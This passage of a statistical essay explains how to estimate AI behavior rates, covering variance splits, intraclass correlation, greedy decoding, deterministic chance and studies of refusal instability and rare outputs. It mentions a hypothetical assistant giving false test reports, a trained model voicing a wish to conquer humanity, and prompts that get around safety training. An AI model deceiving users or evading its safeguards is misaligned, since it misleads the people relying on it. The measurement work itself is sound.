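| 100 inputs, unlimited responses | 0 | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 inputs, 1 response each | 0.0095 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |

For model B, nine of every ten responses in the second test add no information, because they give the same result as the first. For model C, ten responses per input remove nearly all the error that repetition can remove.

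Miller works through a case in which p(x) is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The input variance is then 1/12 and the sampling variance is 1/6. Compared with one response per question, two responses cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of responses can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against adding more responses once the sampling variance divided by K is much smaller than the input variance.

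When a single token decides the label, as in a multiple-choice question that the model answers immediately, reading p(x) from the next-token probabilities takes one run and has the same effect as unlimited repetition. Lowering the temperature is not a substitute because, as Miller warns, it can turn sampling variance into input variance.

The last row of the table shows that, for every model, 1,000 responses to 1,000 different inputs give a standard error no larger than 1,000 responses to 100 inputs. A tester who only wants the overall rate, and who can get new inputs without extra effort, should therefore never repeat an input. However, the tester then learns nothing about how the variance splits between sampling and inputs. Using each of 500 inputs twice is a reasonable compromise. The standard error is 0.0095 for model A, 0.013 for model B and 0.011 for model C, and the pairs of responses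 show roughly how the variance splits.

New inputs are rarely free, though, because someone has to write and check them. If a new input costs as much as c responses, the cheapest way to reach a given standard error uses

K = √( c × sampling variance / input variance )

responses per input. For model C, with inputs that cost 20 responses each, K is 5. The formula needs both parts of the variance, so the tester has to estimate them first, from a pilot or an earlier test.

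### Estimating the two parts

For each input, a tester can calculate the share of its K responses that show the behavior. The variance of these shares overestimates the input variance, because each share comes from only K draws and so varies even when p(x) does not. With five responses per input, model A's shares would have a variance of 0.09/5 = 0.018, although its p(x) is the same for every input. A tester who took this figure as the input variance would wrongly attribute a fifth of the total variance to differences between inputs.

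*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026), a paper on tests of code-writing models, gives formulas that correct for this. If q_i is the share for input i, then

sampling variance ≈ average over inputs of q_i(1 − q_i) × K/(K − 1)

input variance ≈ variance of the q_i − (sampling variance)/K

With one response per input (K = 1), the data contain no information about the split, and the formulas are undefined because the factor K/(K − 1) divides by zero. With K = 2, the estimated sampling variance is half the share of inputs on which the two responses disagree.

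Adding more inputs does not fix the error in the uncorrected method, because every input contributes the same bias. Wang showed this using pairs of models' answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. He treated values computed from about 1,000 answers per problem as the truth and compared them with estimates that used only five. Without the correction, estimates of the input variance of the difference between two models were typically off by 70%, even when resampling raised the number of problems to 2,000.

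The corrected estimate can be negative. For a model like A, whose true input variance is 0, this would happen in about half of all tests. A slightly negative value means the test showed no sign of differences between inputs.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the input variance divided by the total variance. It is 0 for model A, 1 for model B and 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44, for model C. It also equals the correlation between the labels of two responses to the same input, which explains the name. For example, two responses from model B to the same input always have the same label, so the correlation is 1.

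The ICC shows how much a tester loses by repeating inputs instead of drawing new ones. We can rewrite the square of the standard error as

m(1 − m)/(NK) × (1 + (K − 1) × ICC)

The first factor is the variance that NK independent responses would give. The second, 1 + (K − 1) × ICC, is the design effect, which survey statisticians use when they interview several people from the same household or village. Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. For 100 inputs with ten responses each, the design effect is 1 for model A, 5 for model C and 10 for model B, so the 1,000 responses are as informative as 1,000, 200 and 100 independent ones, respectively.

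Miller recommends averaging the responses to each input and then calculating the standard error from the N averages. This accounts for both parts of the variance without estimating either. A common mistake is to put all NK responses into the formula for independent data, which for model C gives a standard error of 0.0095 instead of the correct 0.021.

The ICC also limits how much repetition can lower the variance of the rate. Compared with one response per input, unlimited repetition lowers it by a share of 1 − ICC, which is 100% for model A, 56% for model C and 0% for model B. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* points out that a tester can estimate this limit from a pilot without knowing what inputs or responses cost.

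Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the ICC and the within-query variance alongside an AI agent's accuracy. They also argue that when a developer considers replacing a component of an agent, a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC improves too. That rule seems too strict. Suppose one component has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly and its replacement has a 90% chance. The replacement is clearly better, but the ICC is 0 for both because all the questions are equally hard for each component. The within-query variance does reflect the improvement, falling from 0.25 to 0.09.

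When the label marks bad behavior, a high ICC means that the behavior is predictable from the input. This may make it easier to find and fix, but also easier to trigger on purpose.

A model's ICC also depends on which inputs are tested. If a tester used only the 20% of inputs on which model C sometimes shows the behavior, model C's rate would be 50% and its ICC would be 0, with the same weights and decoding settings. The input variance, like the behavior rate, depends on both the model and the population of inputs. Models A and B, for example, have input variances of 0 and 0.09 on the same population. Miller calls the input variance a property of the population of questions, which is correct for a given model.

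### An example with ten inputs and ten seeds

*Behavioral Couplings* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a model to show one behavior can bring out another. The researchers trained models on documents about an invented character with two traits, such as loving owls and loving acacia trees. They then trained the models to show one trait and checked for the other. A language model wrote ten test inputs for each behavior. The researchers ran every input with the same ten seeds, at temperature 0.5 and top-p 0.8, and a second language model judged the 100 responses per behavior.

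If the ICC were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 100 responses would carry as much information as about 18 independent ones. As K grows, the equivalent number of independent responses approaches N/ICC, which is 20 here, so even a thousand seeds per input would add less than two. Twenty inputs with five seeds each would also take 100 responses but would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones.

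The error bars in the paper measure only the sampling part of the variation. Hahm and colleagues calculated the behavior rate separately for each seed and reported the standard deviation of the ten rates, but every seed used the same ten inputs. Suppose a model always showed the behavior on one of the ten inputs and never on the others. The paper's method would give a rate of 10% with a standard deviation of zero. But if 10% of all possible inputs triggered the behavior, a new set of ten would contain none of these inputs 35% of the time and two or more 26% of the time.

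The error bars give some information about the split. In one comparison, the researchers trained a model on interest in chemistry, which the documents had not mentioned, and it expressed a wish to conquer humanity in 10% of responses, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points across seeds. The standard deviation would be about 9.5 points if ten inputs each had a p(x) of 0.1, about 7.1 if two inputs each had a p(x) of 0.5, and zero if one input had a p(x) of 1. The result rules out a pattern like model B's, but ten seeds are too few to distinguish model A's pattern from model C's.

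Another figure in the same table is harder to explain. A model trained to prefer eagles named the acacia as its favorite tree in 9% of responses, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. Independent draws at that rate should give about 9 points at most. The excess could be luck, or it could come from the shared seeds if the software restarted its random generator for each question. Ten similar questions about a favorite tree would then get the same random numbers, so their answers would tend to agree. The responses would not be independent even across inputs, so the standard error formula would give too low a value.

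In the main results, the second behavior never appeared when the researchers skipped the documents and appeared in 23% to 93% of responses when they included them. At an ICC of 0.5, even a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 12 points, so most of these differences are far too large to be due to chance. The smallest, 23% against none, is less convincing because it would be equivalent to about four cases in 18 against none in 18.

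### Inputs that resemble each other

The analysis so far assumes that inputs are drawn independently. But test authors often write a few scenarios and produce many versions of each by changing names, numbers or wording. Versions of one scenario tend to have a similar p(x), so the same design effect applies at the scenario level, with the number of versions per scenario replacing K and the correlation between those versions replacing the ICC.

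Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how much test scores vary on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems built from templates. Scores on tests of 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. When the 100 problems came from only ten templates, with ten versions of each, the standard deviation rose to 9.2 points. Error bars that treated the problems as independent stayed about as wide, so 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

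In a pilot, the correlation between versions of one template was 0.74. This gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66, and its square root, 2.77, is the predicted ratio of the standard deviations. On templates kept out of the pilot, the measured ratio was 3.52. Most of the gap arose because the tests with 100 templates drew a large share of a small pool, so their scores varied less than usual. When Qiu corrected for this, the prediction rose to 3.49.

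Qiu also warns against overinterpreting a good fit. On MATH-500, grouping problems by subject and difficulty inflated the variance similarly, and the formula predicted this inflation fairly well, although the problems had no common source. The formula works for any grouping that explains some of the variance, so a high ICC shows that p(x) differs between groups of inputs but not why.

### When input variance counts as error

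Whether the input variance belongs in the error bar depends on whether the tester wants the behavior rate on the test's own inputs or on the wider set of similar inputs. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report published by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions. According to the report, the two can differ meaningfully.

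If the inputs are a sample and the tester wants the rate for the population, the input variance counts as error, because another sample would have given a different result. This is true even when the model always gives the same response to the same input. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without randomness and get 50 and 52 right. The second model's lead is little evidence that it is better, since the number of right answers would vary by about five from one set of questions to another.

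If the tester cares only about the inputs on the list, their differences are not a source of error. Wang mentions a driving test whose questions the authorities have published. A company whose software sends a model the same 100 standard requests every night is in a similar position. The standard error then contains only the sampling part:

SE = √( E[p(x)(1 − p(x))] / (NK) )

With 100 such requests and ten responses to each, the standard error is 0.0095 for model A, 0 for model B and 0.0071 for model C. A single run of the list gives the exact rate for model B. The usual formula, √(m(1 − m)/N), is also not useful to the company, because it would give a standard error of 0.03 after one run of the list for any of the three models.

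Many cases lie between these two. Suppose a company has 200 standard requests and tests a random 100 of them. The sample covers half of the population, so the input variance counts only in part. Qiu's more exact prediction accounts for this by multiplying the input variance by 1 − N/M when the tester draws N of M inputs without repeats. For model C with ten responses per request, the standard error is then about 0.016. It would be 0.021 if the population were unlimited, and 0.0071 if the company cared only about the 100 requests it tested.

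Treating inputs as a sample also assumes that they were drawn from a population. The ten inputs in the study by Hahm and colleagues came from one request to a language model for ten questions with varied wording. At best, they represent the questions that this model would write in reply to this request, and they are not independent because the model wrote them together. A standard error calculated from them estimates how much the rate might change with another batch of the same kind, not how much it might change with questions that users ask.

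### Intervals for small test sets

The central limit theorem says that the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve, so we can use the standard error to calculate an error bar. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the measured rate to 1.96 above it. For 10 cases in 100 independent responses, this interval is 4.1% to 15.9%.

The approximation is poor when there are few inputs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates, spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and counted how often the 95% intervals contained the true rate. The intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time in tests with 100 questions, and less often in smaller tests.

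The method fails most visibly when a test finds no cases. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the interval contains only 0%. If a rare behavior has a true rate of 1%, there is a 37% chance that 100 independent responses contain no cases, and the interval then misses the true rate.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements, each of which takes one or two lines of code. The Wilson interval gives 5.5% to 17.4% for 10 cases in 100 and 0% to 3.7% for none in 100. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every rate as equally likely, then updates on the counts, gives similar results.

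Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. Miller considers the central limit theorem adequate when there are many questions, and Wang thinks the errors at 100 questions are significant only at very high confidence levels. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual intervals work for large tests but decline to say how many questions make them safe. They argue that the alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse on large tests, so there is little reason to risk using the usual intervals. This argument is strong for behaviors with rates near zero, where the usual interval can shrink to zero width.

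Neither replacement handles repeated inputs, because both assume independent responses. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated grouped questions. The standard correction for groups, which Miller recommends, gave intervals that were too narrow in small tests, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups worked at every size they tried. In that model, each group has its own success rate, and a number d controls how closely these rates cluster around the overall rate. If each group consists of repeated responses to one input, the ICC is 1/(1 + d), so the method estimates the overall rate while allowing for uncertainty about the ICC.

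Uncertainty about the ICC is greatest when a test finds no cases of a behavior. Suppose ten inputs with ten responses each produce none. If the ICC is 0, the 100 responses are independent, and the Wilson interval reaches up to 3.7%. If the ICC is 1, they are equivalent to only ten independent responses, and the interval reaches up to 28%. It is impossible to tell from the data which ICC is right, because 100 identical labels have no variance to split between sampling and inputs.

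## What a rate means under greedy decoding

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, which removes sampling variance from a test. With exact arithmetic, each input leads to one response, and a consistent scorer always gives that response the same label. Every p(x) is then 0 or 1, so the behavior rate is the share of inputs whose one response shows the behavior. If a greedily decoded programming assistant has a false report rate of 10%, it gives a false report every time on a tenth of the inputs and never on the others. A user who receives a false report can't get an honest one by resending the same input.

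Under greedy decoding, all the variation lies between inputs, so running an input again adds no information. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is therefore 1 for any rate other than 0% or 100%.

### From sampled rates to greedy rates

Models A, B and C all show a behavior in 10% of sampled responses. Model A has a p(x) of 10% on every input, model B has a p(x) of 100% on a tenth of its inputs, and model C has a p(x) of 50% on a fifth of its inputs. Suppose a single choice between two tokens, such as "passed" and "timed", determines whether the behavior occurs. Greedy decoding then always produces the behavior on inputs where p(x) at T = 1 is above 50%, and never on inputs where it is below 50%.

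| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled rate at T = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Greedy rate | 0% | 10% | anywhere from 0% to 20% |

Model C's greedy rate is uncertain because the two tokens tie on a fifth of its inputs, and rounding errors or the software's rule for ties determine which one the decoder takes. The rate could be anywhere from 0%, if the decoder never takes the token that produces the behavior on those inputs, to 20%, if it always does.

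Very small differences between models can have the same effect. Suppose two versions of model C have a p(x) of 51% and 49% on that fifth of the inputs. Their greedy rates are 20% and 0%, but their sampled rates are 10.2% and 9.8%, so close that a tester would need about 45,000 responses from each version, all to different inputs, before the gap reached two standard errors.

When the choice is between two tokens, the greedy rate can be at most twice the sampled rate at T = 1, because each input on which greedy decoding produces the behavior has a p(x) of at least 50%. This limit doesn't hold with more than two tokens. For example, if a model gives "passed" a probability of 10.1% and divides the rest equally among nine words that begin honest reports, each of those words has just under 10%, so greedy decoding produces a false report every time.

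### Greedy decoding is not a majority vote

A model's greedy response can differ from its most common behavior under sampling, because greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step and several different tokens can lead to the same behavior. Suppose a model receives a borderline request and can begin its response with one of four tokens. "Sorry" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to a refusal, while "Sure", "Here" and "Okay" each have a probability of 0.2 and lead to compliance. The model complies in 60% of sampled responses, but under greedy decoding it always starts with "Sorry" and refuses.

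The compliance rate falls gradually as the temperature is lowered, from 68% at T = 2 to 60% at T = 1 and 43% at T = 0.5. It falls because the probability of complying is divided among three openings. If further training taught the model to use "Sure" in place of the other two, "Sure" would have a probability of 0.6. The sampled rate at T = 1 would still be 60%, but the greedy rate of compliance on this request would go from 0% to 100%. A change in wording alone can therefore change a greedy rate.

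A real majority vote requires sampling. If a tester sampled 101 responses to this request, there would be about a 98% chance that most of them complied. Researchers take such votes on reasoning problems with a method called self-consistency, in which they sample several chains of reasoning and keep the most common final answer. According to Joshi and colleagues, this greatly improves scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

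Greedy decoding doesn't always find the most probable whole response. Suppose "I" has a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "Sure" has 0.4. After "I", two continuations each have a probability of 0.5, so each complete response has a probability of 0.3. After "Sure", one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete response has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding picks "I" because it is the more probable first token, and so it can't produce the more probable response that starts with "Sure".

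Joshi and colleagues claim that tests without sampling systematically underestimate rare but dangerous outputs. This is true of Model A, where a behavior with a p(x) of 10% on every input never appears under greedy decoding if the choice is between two tokens. But greedy decoding can also overestimate a behavior's rate. If "Sorry" in the example above had led to harmful text and the other three openings to harmless text, the greedy rate would be 100% and the sampled rate 40%. Only experiments can show which error is more common.

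### Lower temperature and the size of error bars

Greedy decoding eliminates sampling variance, but it usually doesn't make the result more precise. Miller gives two examples that show why. In one, the model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and p(x) at T = 1 is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, as in his earlier case. Greedy decoding turns every p(x) above one half into 1 and every p(x) below one half into 0.

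| | T = 1 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Input variance | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Sampling variance | 1/6 | 0 |
| Total variance of one response | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Standard error, 100 questions, one response each | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Standard error, 100 questions, unlimited responses each | 0.029 | 0.050 |

The total variance stays the same because it depends only on the rate, which is 50% in both cases. Greedy decoding moves the sampling variance into the input variance, which repeating the same questions cannot reduce. Miller describes this as tripling the minimum variance, from 1/12 to 1/4. A greedy test would need 300 questions to match the precision that repeated sampling could reach with 100.

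In Miller's other example, p(x) is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1. Three quarters of the questions have a p(x) above one half, so the score rises from 66.7% at T = 1 to 75% under greedy decoding. The input variance rises about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16, but the total variance of one response falls slightly, from 2/9 to 3/16. This lowers the standard error for 100 questions from 0.047 to 0.043, though the smaller standard error applies to the greedy score, not the score at T = 1. Model A is the extreme case, with a greedy rate of 0% and a standard error of zero, even though its sampled rate is 10%.

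If a tester cares only about a fixed list of inputs, one greedy run of the list gives an exact rate. But that rate applies only to greedy decoding, and it can be far from the rate users would experience if the deployed system samples its responses.

### Whether a deterministic system can have probabilities

Under greedy decoding, nothing is left to chance once the tester has chosen the input, even though a rate of 10% looks like a probability. Popper, who assigned propensities to whole experiments, wrote that "objective physical probabilities are incompatible with determinism". Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, quotes this as an example of a widespread view. David Lewis argued similarly that if the chance of a coin landing heads is zero or one, it cannot also be 50%.

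Emery's *Chance and Determinism* explains the intuition behind this view with a horse race. If it is already determined that one horse will win, it seems wrong to say that another has a 50% chance of winning. By the same reasoning, a greedily decoded model has a propensity of either 0 or 1 to give a false report on each input. The 10% is then only the share of inputs on which it gives a false report.

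Sampled responses are also deterministic once the seed is set. If deterministic systems have only propensities of 0 and 1, then the 10% probability of "passed" at T = 1 isn't a propensity either, unless the seed comes from a random physical process. Someone who accepts p(x) as an objective probability in an ordinary sampled test therefore needs to explain how deterministic systems can have probabilities, and that explanation might also apply to greedy decoding.

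Luke Glynn complains that philosophers have often assumed without argument that determinism rules out chance. Emery describes an argument that the two are compatible, based on the physics of gases. In classical physics, the positions and speeds of the particles determine everything a gas will do. Yet physicists explain why a gas spreads through a box by saying that it is extremely improbable for the gas to gather in one corner. The gas would spread whatever anyone believed about it, so the probability in this explanation can't just measure someone's ignorance. Opponents reply that the exact starting state of the gas already explains its behavior. Emery answers that probabilistic explanations are a standard part of science, so accepting them is the default view.

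### The roulette wheel

The method of arbitrary functions is a way to get probabilities from deterministic systems. Johannes von Kries and Henri Poincaré proposed it in the late nineteenth century, and Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s. Strevens's *Probability Out Of Determinism* explains it with a wheel that has equal red and black sections and a fixed pointer. The wheel's starting speed determines which color stops at the pointer.

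Suppose, to simplify, that the result switches between red and black each time the starting speed increases by 0.01 turns per second. One person spins the wheel gently, at speeds spread smoothly between 1 and 2 turns per second. These speeds cover 100 bands, half of which lead to red. Another person spins it harder, at speeds spread smoothly between 2 and 4 turns per second, which cover 200 bands. Both get red about half the time, even though their speeds don't overlap. If only a third of the sections were red, both would get red about a third of the time.

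Strevens calls a system microconstant if the share of starting conditions that lead to an outcome is the same in every small, but not too small, range. He calls that share the strike ratio. In a microconstant system, the outcome's frequency is close to the strike ratio for nearly any smooth spread of starting conditions. The exceptions are spreads that rise and fall in step with the bands. For example, someone who could set the speed precisely enough to hit only the red bands would get red every time.

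To derive a probability, the method needs an assumption about the starting speeds as well as the mechanics of the wheel. De Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, points out that the method is a mathematical theorem that starts with a probability distribution over speeds and reaches conclusions about that same distribution. The theorem doesn't determine whether those probabilities are frequencies, degrees of belief or something else.

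Philosophers have filled this gap in different ways. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, starts from reasonable degrees of belief. Strevens uses facts about how often people spin the wheel at each speed. On his account, red has a probability equal to the strike ratio if the wheel is microconstant and the speeds in nearly all long series of spins are smoothly spread. De Canson's objection is serious for anyone who wants the mechanics alone to make a probability objective. It matters less to a tester, who can count how often users send each kind of input. The theorem gives the tester a condition under which the exact mixture of inputs doesn't matter.

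### Whether inputs to a language model meet the condition

For a greedily decoded model, the input corresponds to the starting speed. If the model were microconstant, its rate would be about the same for almost any population of users, and we could reasonably attribute the rate to the weights and greedy decoding without mentioning the inputs.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes an imaginary model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. Changing one letter of the input gives a code that looks unrelated to the old one. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but estimating the probability of that code is easy, because one can treat the codes as random. About one input in 16 gives a code that starts with the digit 7, whether the inputs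 are recipes or legal questions.

Actual language models do not behave like this, because training makes them respond similarly to similar requests. This makes them useful, and it also means that the behavior tends to be common in some regions of the input space and rare in others. If the greedily decoded assistant gives false reports more often to users pressing for a release than to patient ones, its overall rate of false reports depends on the share of users who are pressing, however smooth the mixture is.

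Qiu's results on arithmetic problems are also evidence against microconstancy. Scores on different versions of one template were strongly correlated. If each template is a small region of the input space, a microconstant model would have the same success rate in every region, and the correlation would be close to zero.

It is also harder to say which inputs are close together. Speeds lie on a line, but adding the word "not" to a prompt can reverse what it asks for, and two prompts with no words in common can ask for the same thing. Strevens notes that microconstancy depends on how one measures the starting conditions, and there is no single natural way to measure the distance between prompts.

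The inputs people send to a model are not smoothly distributed. A company may send the same template thousands of times a day. Someone trying to get harmful text out of a model keeps changing the prompt until one works, which steers their inputs toward those that produce harmful text.

The condition may still hold approximately within a narrow group of inputs. If prompts differ only in an order number or a customer's name, and the top tokens have nearly equal probabilities, such details could change which token is chosen without any pattern. The rate would then be about the same for any large set of order numbers. Jacob Rosenthal defines the probability of an outcome as the share of starting states that lead to it, and he requires that share to be about the same in any region that is not too small. Testers can check this by dividing the inputs by topic, length or type of user and comparing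 the rates. If the rates agree, the mix of those groups has little effect on the overall rate, although an untried division could still reveal a difference.

Strevens also distinguishes frequencies that reflect a stable process from accidental ones. If half the balls in an urn are red, about half of 500 further draws would be red. But if 20 of a country's 200 presidents were named James, there is no reason to expect that 10% of its future presidents will be. A greedy rate of 10% is like the urn frequency as long as the tester draws new inputs from the same population, because another 500 inputs would probably give about 10% again. The rate could be a poor guide to behavior on inputs from a different population.

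### Counting rare outputs over inputs

Wu and Hilton, who worked at the Alignment Research Center, explicitly define their rate over inputs. For a model M, an input distribution D and a property C that is 1 when the output shows the behavior, they want to estimate

Pr_{x∼D}[C(M(x)) = 1]

In their experiments, the model outputs the single token with the highest score, and the behavior is outputting a particular target token. The model runs at temperature 0, so all the probability comes from the choice of input. A rate of one in a million means that the model always outputs the target token on one input in a million, weighted by frequency, and never on the rest. Jones and colleagues studied a different kind of rare behavior, in which a model usually refuses a request but complies in a small share of its responses to that same request.

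The researchers tested three small models, with one, two and four layers, on eight input distributions, including strings of English words, strings of hexadecimal characters, and "He screamed:" followed by capital letters. They ran each model on 2^32 inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution to find the true rates, then chose 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The estimation methods could run the model only 65,536 times, so simply counting would almost always have found no cases.

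One group of methods uses importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution where the behavior is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose a model shows a behavior when, and only when, the input contains a word that appears in one input in a million. A tester could put the word in half of the inputs and count each occurrence of the behavior as 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002, of an occurrence. The average would be the correct rate of one in a million. It is hard to know which inputs to make more common, so the researchers used the model's gradients, which show how changing each input token would affect the target's score.

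Another method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, can estimate a rate without finding an input that triggers the behavior. It records the model's internal activations just before the output, splits each record into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the method counts how many would produce the target token. It assumes that the two parts are independent, but Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that it only makes them uncorrelated, a weaker condition, and find that it tends to overestimate rare events.

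Importance sampling performed best in Wu and Hilton's comparison, but the ranking depends on how errors are scored. For a true rate p and an estimate q, they used the penalty p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, which is 6.7 when the estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 when it is ten times too high. The penalty is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted all the estimates with a curve fitted to the true rates. Parulekar and Liu criticize this step because nobody would know the true rates in practice.

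The paper's method moves toward the rare event in stages and multiplies the probabilities of the stages. For example, six stages with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates are penalized much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate.

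One reason Wu and Hilton give for studying these rates is that they depend on the input distribution. An input that is extremely rare in training may become common in use, especially if someone chooses it deliberately. They suggest testing on a distribution broad enough to give every input the model could receive in deployment at least a tiny probability. A rate above zero on this distribution would show that some input leads to the behavior, though the rate would not predict how often the behavior will occur. So far, the evidence comes from small models, single-token behaviors and mostly artificial strings of independently drawn tokens. These settings are very different from one in which an assistant might carry out a harmful plan, and estimating how often that would happen remains far off.

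### Where greedy tests are useful

Greedy tests are good at showing whether a change to a system has affected its behavior. Suppose a developer runs 200 inputs before and after a software update, with one response per input. If every p(x) is 10% and the update changes nothing, sampling will still give different labels on about 36 inputs. With greedy decoding and reproducible arithmetic, labels can differ only because of the update. Joshi and colleagues, who generally oppose making language models deterministic, accept that identical outputs are very valuable for debugging, regression tests and some scientific audits. They add that once someone finds a prompt that gets around a model's safety training, deterministic decoding makes the failure easy to reproduce.

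A test that uses greedy decoding misses changes in probability that leave the top token in place. In a two-way choice, the probability of a behavior could rise from 1% to 40% without changing any greedy response, but a minor rise from 49% to 51% would look like a complete reversal. Developers can tell these cases apart by also sampling several responses per input.

Reproducing a greedy result exactly also requires reproducible arithmetic, the same hardware and software versions, and no hidden changes to the model. Joshi and colleagues note that OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint" with its responses to help users notice changes, but promises only that outputs will be mostly consistent.

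If a deployed system uses greedy decoding, a greedy test is the right one, provided that the test inputs represent what users send. Repeated inputs then need special attention because copies of the same input usually get the same response. Suppose an assistant receives 10,000 requests a day and 500 of them are copies of one standard request. If the assistant samples its responses and p(x) for that request is 10%, about 50 of the copies will receive a false report each day. Under greedy decoding, either all 500 copies or none of them will receive a false report, apart from near-ties.

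## Experiments that change the decoding and keep the inputs fixed

The most direct way to measure the effect of decoding is to send the same inputs to the same model many times, with different seeds or temperatures. Any difference between two runs must then come from the decoding settings, the random draws, the hardware or the scorer. These experiments can show changes in both the behavior rate and the labels of individual inputs. The labels can change while the rate stays at 10%, for example, if a different 10% of the inputs show the behavior in each run.

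### Refusals at four temperatures

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested whether models' refusals change when the prompt stays fixed and the temperature and seed vary. The October 2026 version covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests from the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, which produced 70,080 responses in total. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The table gives the share of requests whose five responses at one temperature did not all get the same label.

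| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 17.6% | 15.4% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 18.6% | 20.1% | 16.8% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 22.8% | 19.4% |

More than half of the average increase occurs between temperatures 0 and 0.3. Even at T = 1, about 80% of requests got the same label five times. A request with an even chance of refusal and compliance would get the same label five times only 6% of the time, so most of these requests must have p(x) close to 0 or 1. Most of the variation in refusals therefore comes from differences between requests.

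The unstable requests are mostly about copyrighted text. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and found 112 on this topic. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared the most common label, compared with 22% of the requests about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. The compliance rate on copyright requests was 46%. Larsen suggests that responses vary when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. The category figures can't be exact, because copyright, hacking and misinformation alone would account for about 132 unstable requests, but the highest overall share in the paper, 14.3%, amounts to only 125. This discrepancy is too small to explain the gap between copyright and the other topics.

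The compliance rate was lowest at the highest temperature, T = 1, where it was 3.0%. Other counts in the paper give an average of about 6% over all models and temperatures, which implies about 7% for the three lower temperatures. Larsen warns that the rate may have fallen because responses at T = 1 were less coherent, not because they were safer. Some responses may also have moved from full to partial compliance.

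### What a changed label means

Larsen's main result is that 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model, changed label at least once across all 20 responses. This figure combines the effects of seed and temperature. A request that got one label from all five seeds at T = 0 and another from all five at T = 1 would count as unstable, even though the seed made no difference. The figure also grows with the number of responses. If each response has a 2% chance of getting an unusual label, about 10% of requests will show a change in five responses and 33% in twenty. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of responses, whereas the sampling variance doesn't depend on that number.

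A single response from Llama 3.1 8B gets the same label as the majority of the 20 responses to that request 92.5% of the time, and Larsen concludes that single-response tests misclassify the other 7.5% of requests. When the standard is instead the majority of five seeds at the same temperature, agreement is 98.7% at T = 0 and 90.3% at T = 1.

Taking a majority vote over repeated responses treats the most common label as the truth, but a request with a p(x) of 30% has no single true label. In a test set of 100 such requests, sampling one response to each would give a behavior rate of about 30%, which is correct. Majority votes over many responses would mark nearly every request as free of the behavior, so the rate would be close to 0%. Sampling more responses would make the majority labels more repeatable but move the rate further from 30%. Repeated responses are useful for estimating p(x)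 if the tester records the share that show the behavior instead of the majority label.

Unstable labels also change the overall rate less than one might expect from the flip rate, because changes in opposite directions largely cancel. At T = 1, an average of 5.8% of the five responses to a request had a label other than the most common one. The sampling variance of the compliance label was therefore at most 0.058 × 5/4, or about 0.073. If the draws for different requests were independent, the overall rate from one run of 876 requests would have a standard error of at most √(0.073/876), or 0.9 percentage points.

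The scorer, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also causes some label changes. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text under all five seeds for 154 requests, yet the scorer gave mixed labels for nine of them. These nine are among the 81 unstable requests at that temperature, and Larsen calls this a lower bound because the check works only when all five texts match. If the same share of mixed labels, 5.8%, held for all 876 requests, the scorer could have produced about 51 of the 81. For Llama 3.1 8B, only 1 of 643 requests with identical texts got mixed labels, so a noise estimate from one model doesn't transfer to another. Larsen left the scorer at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the mixed labels.

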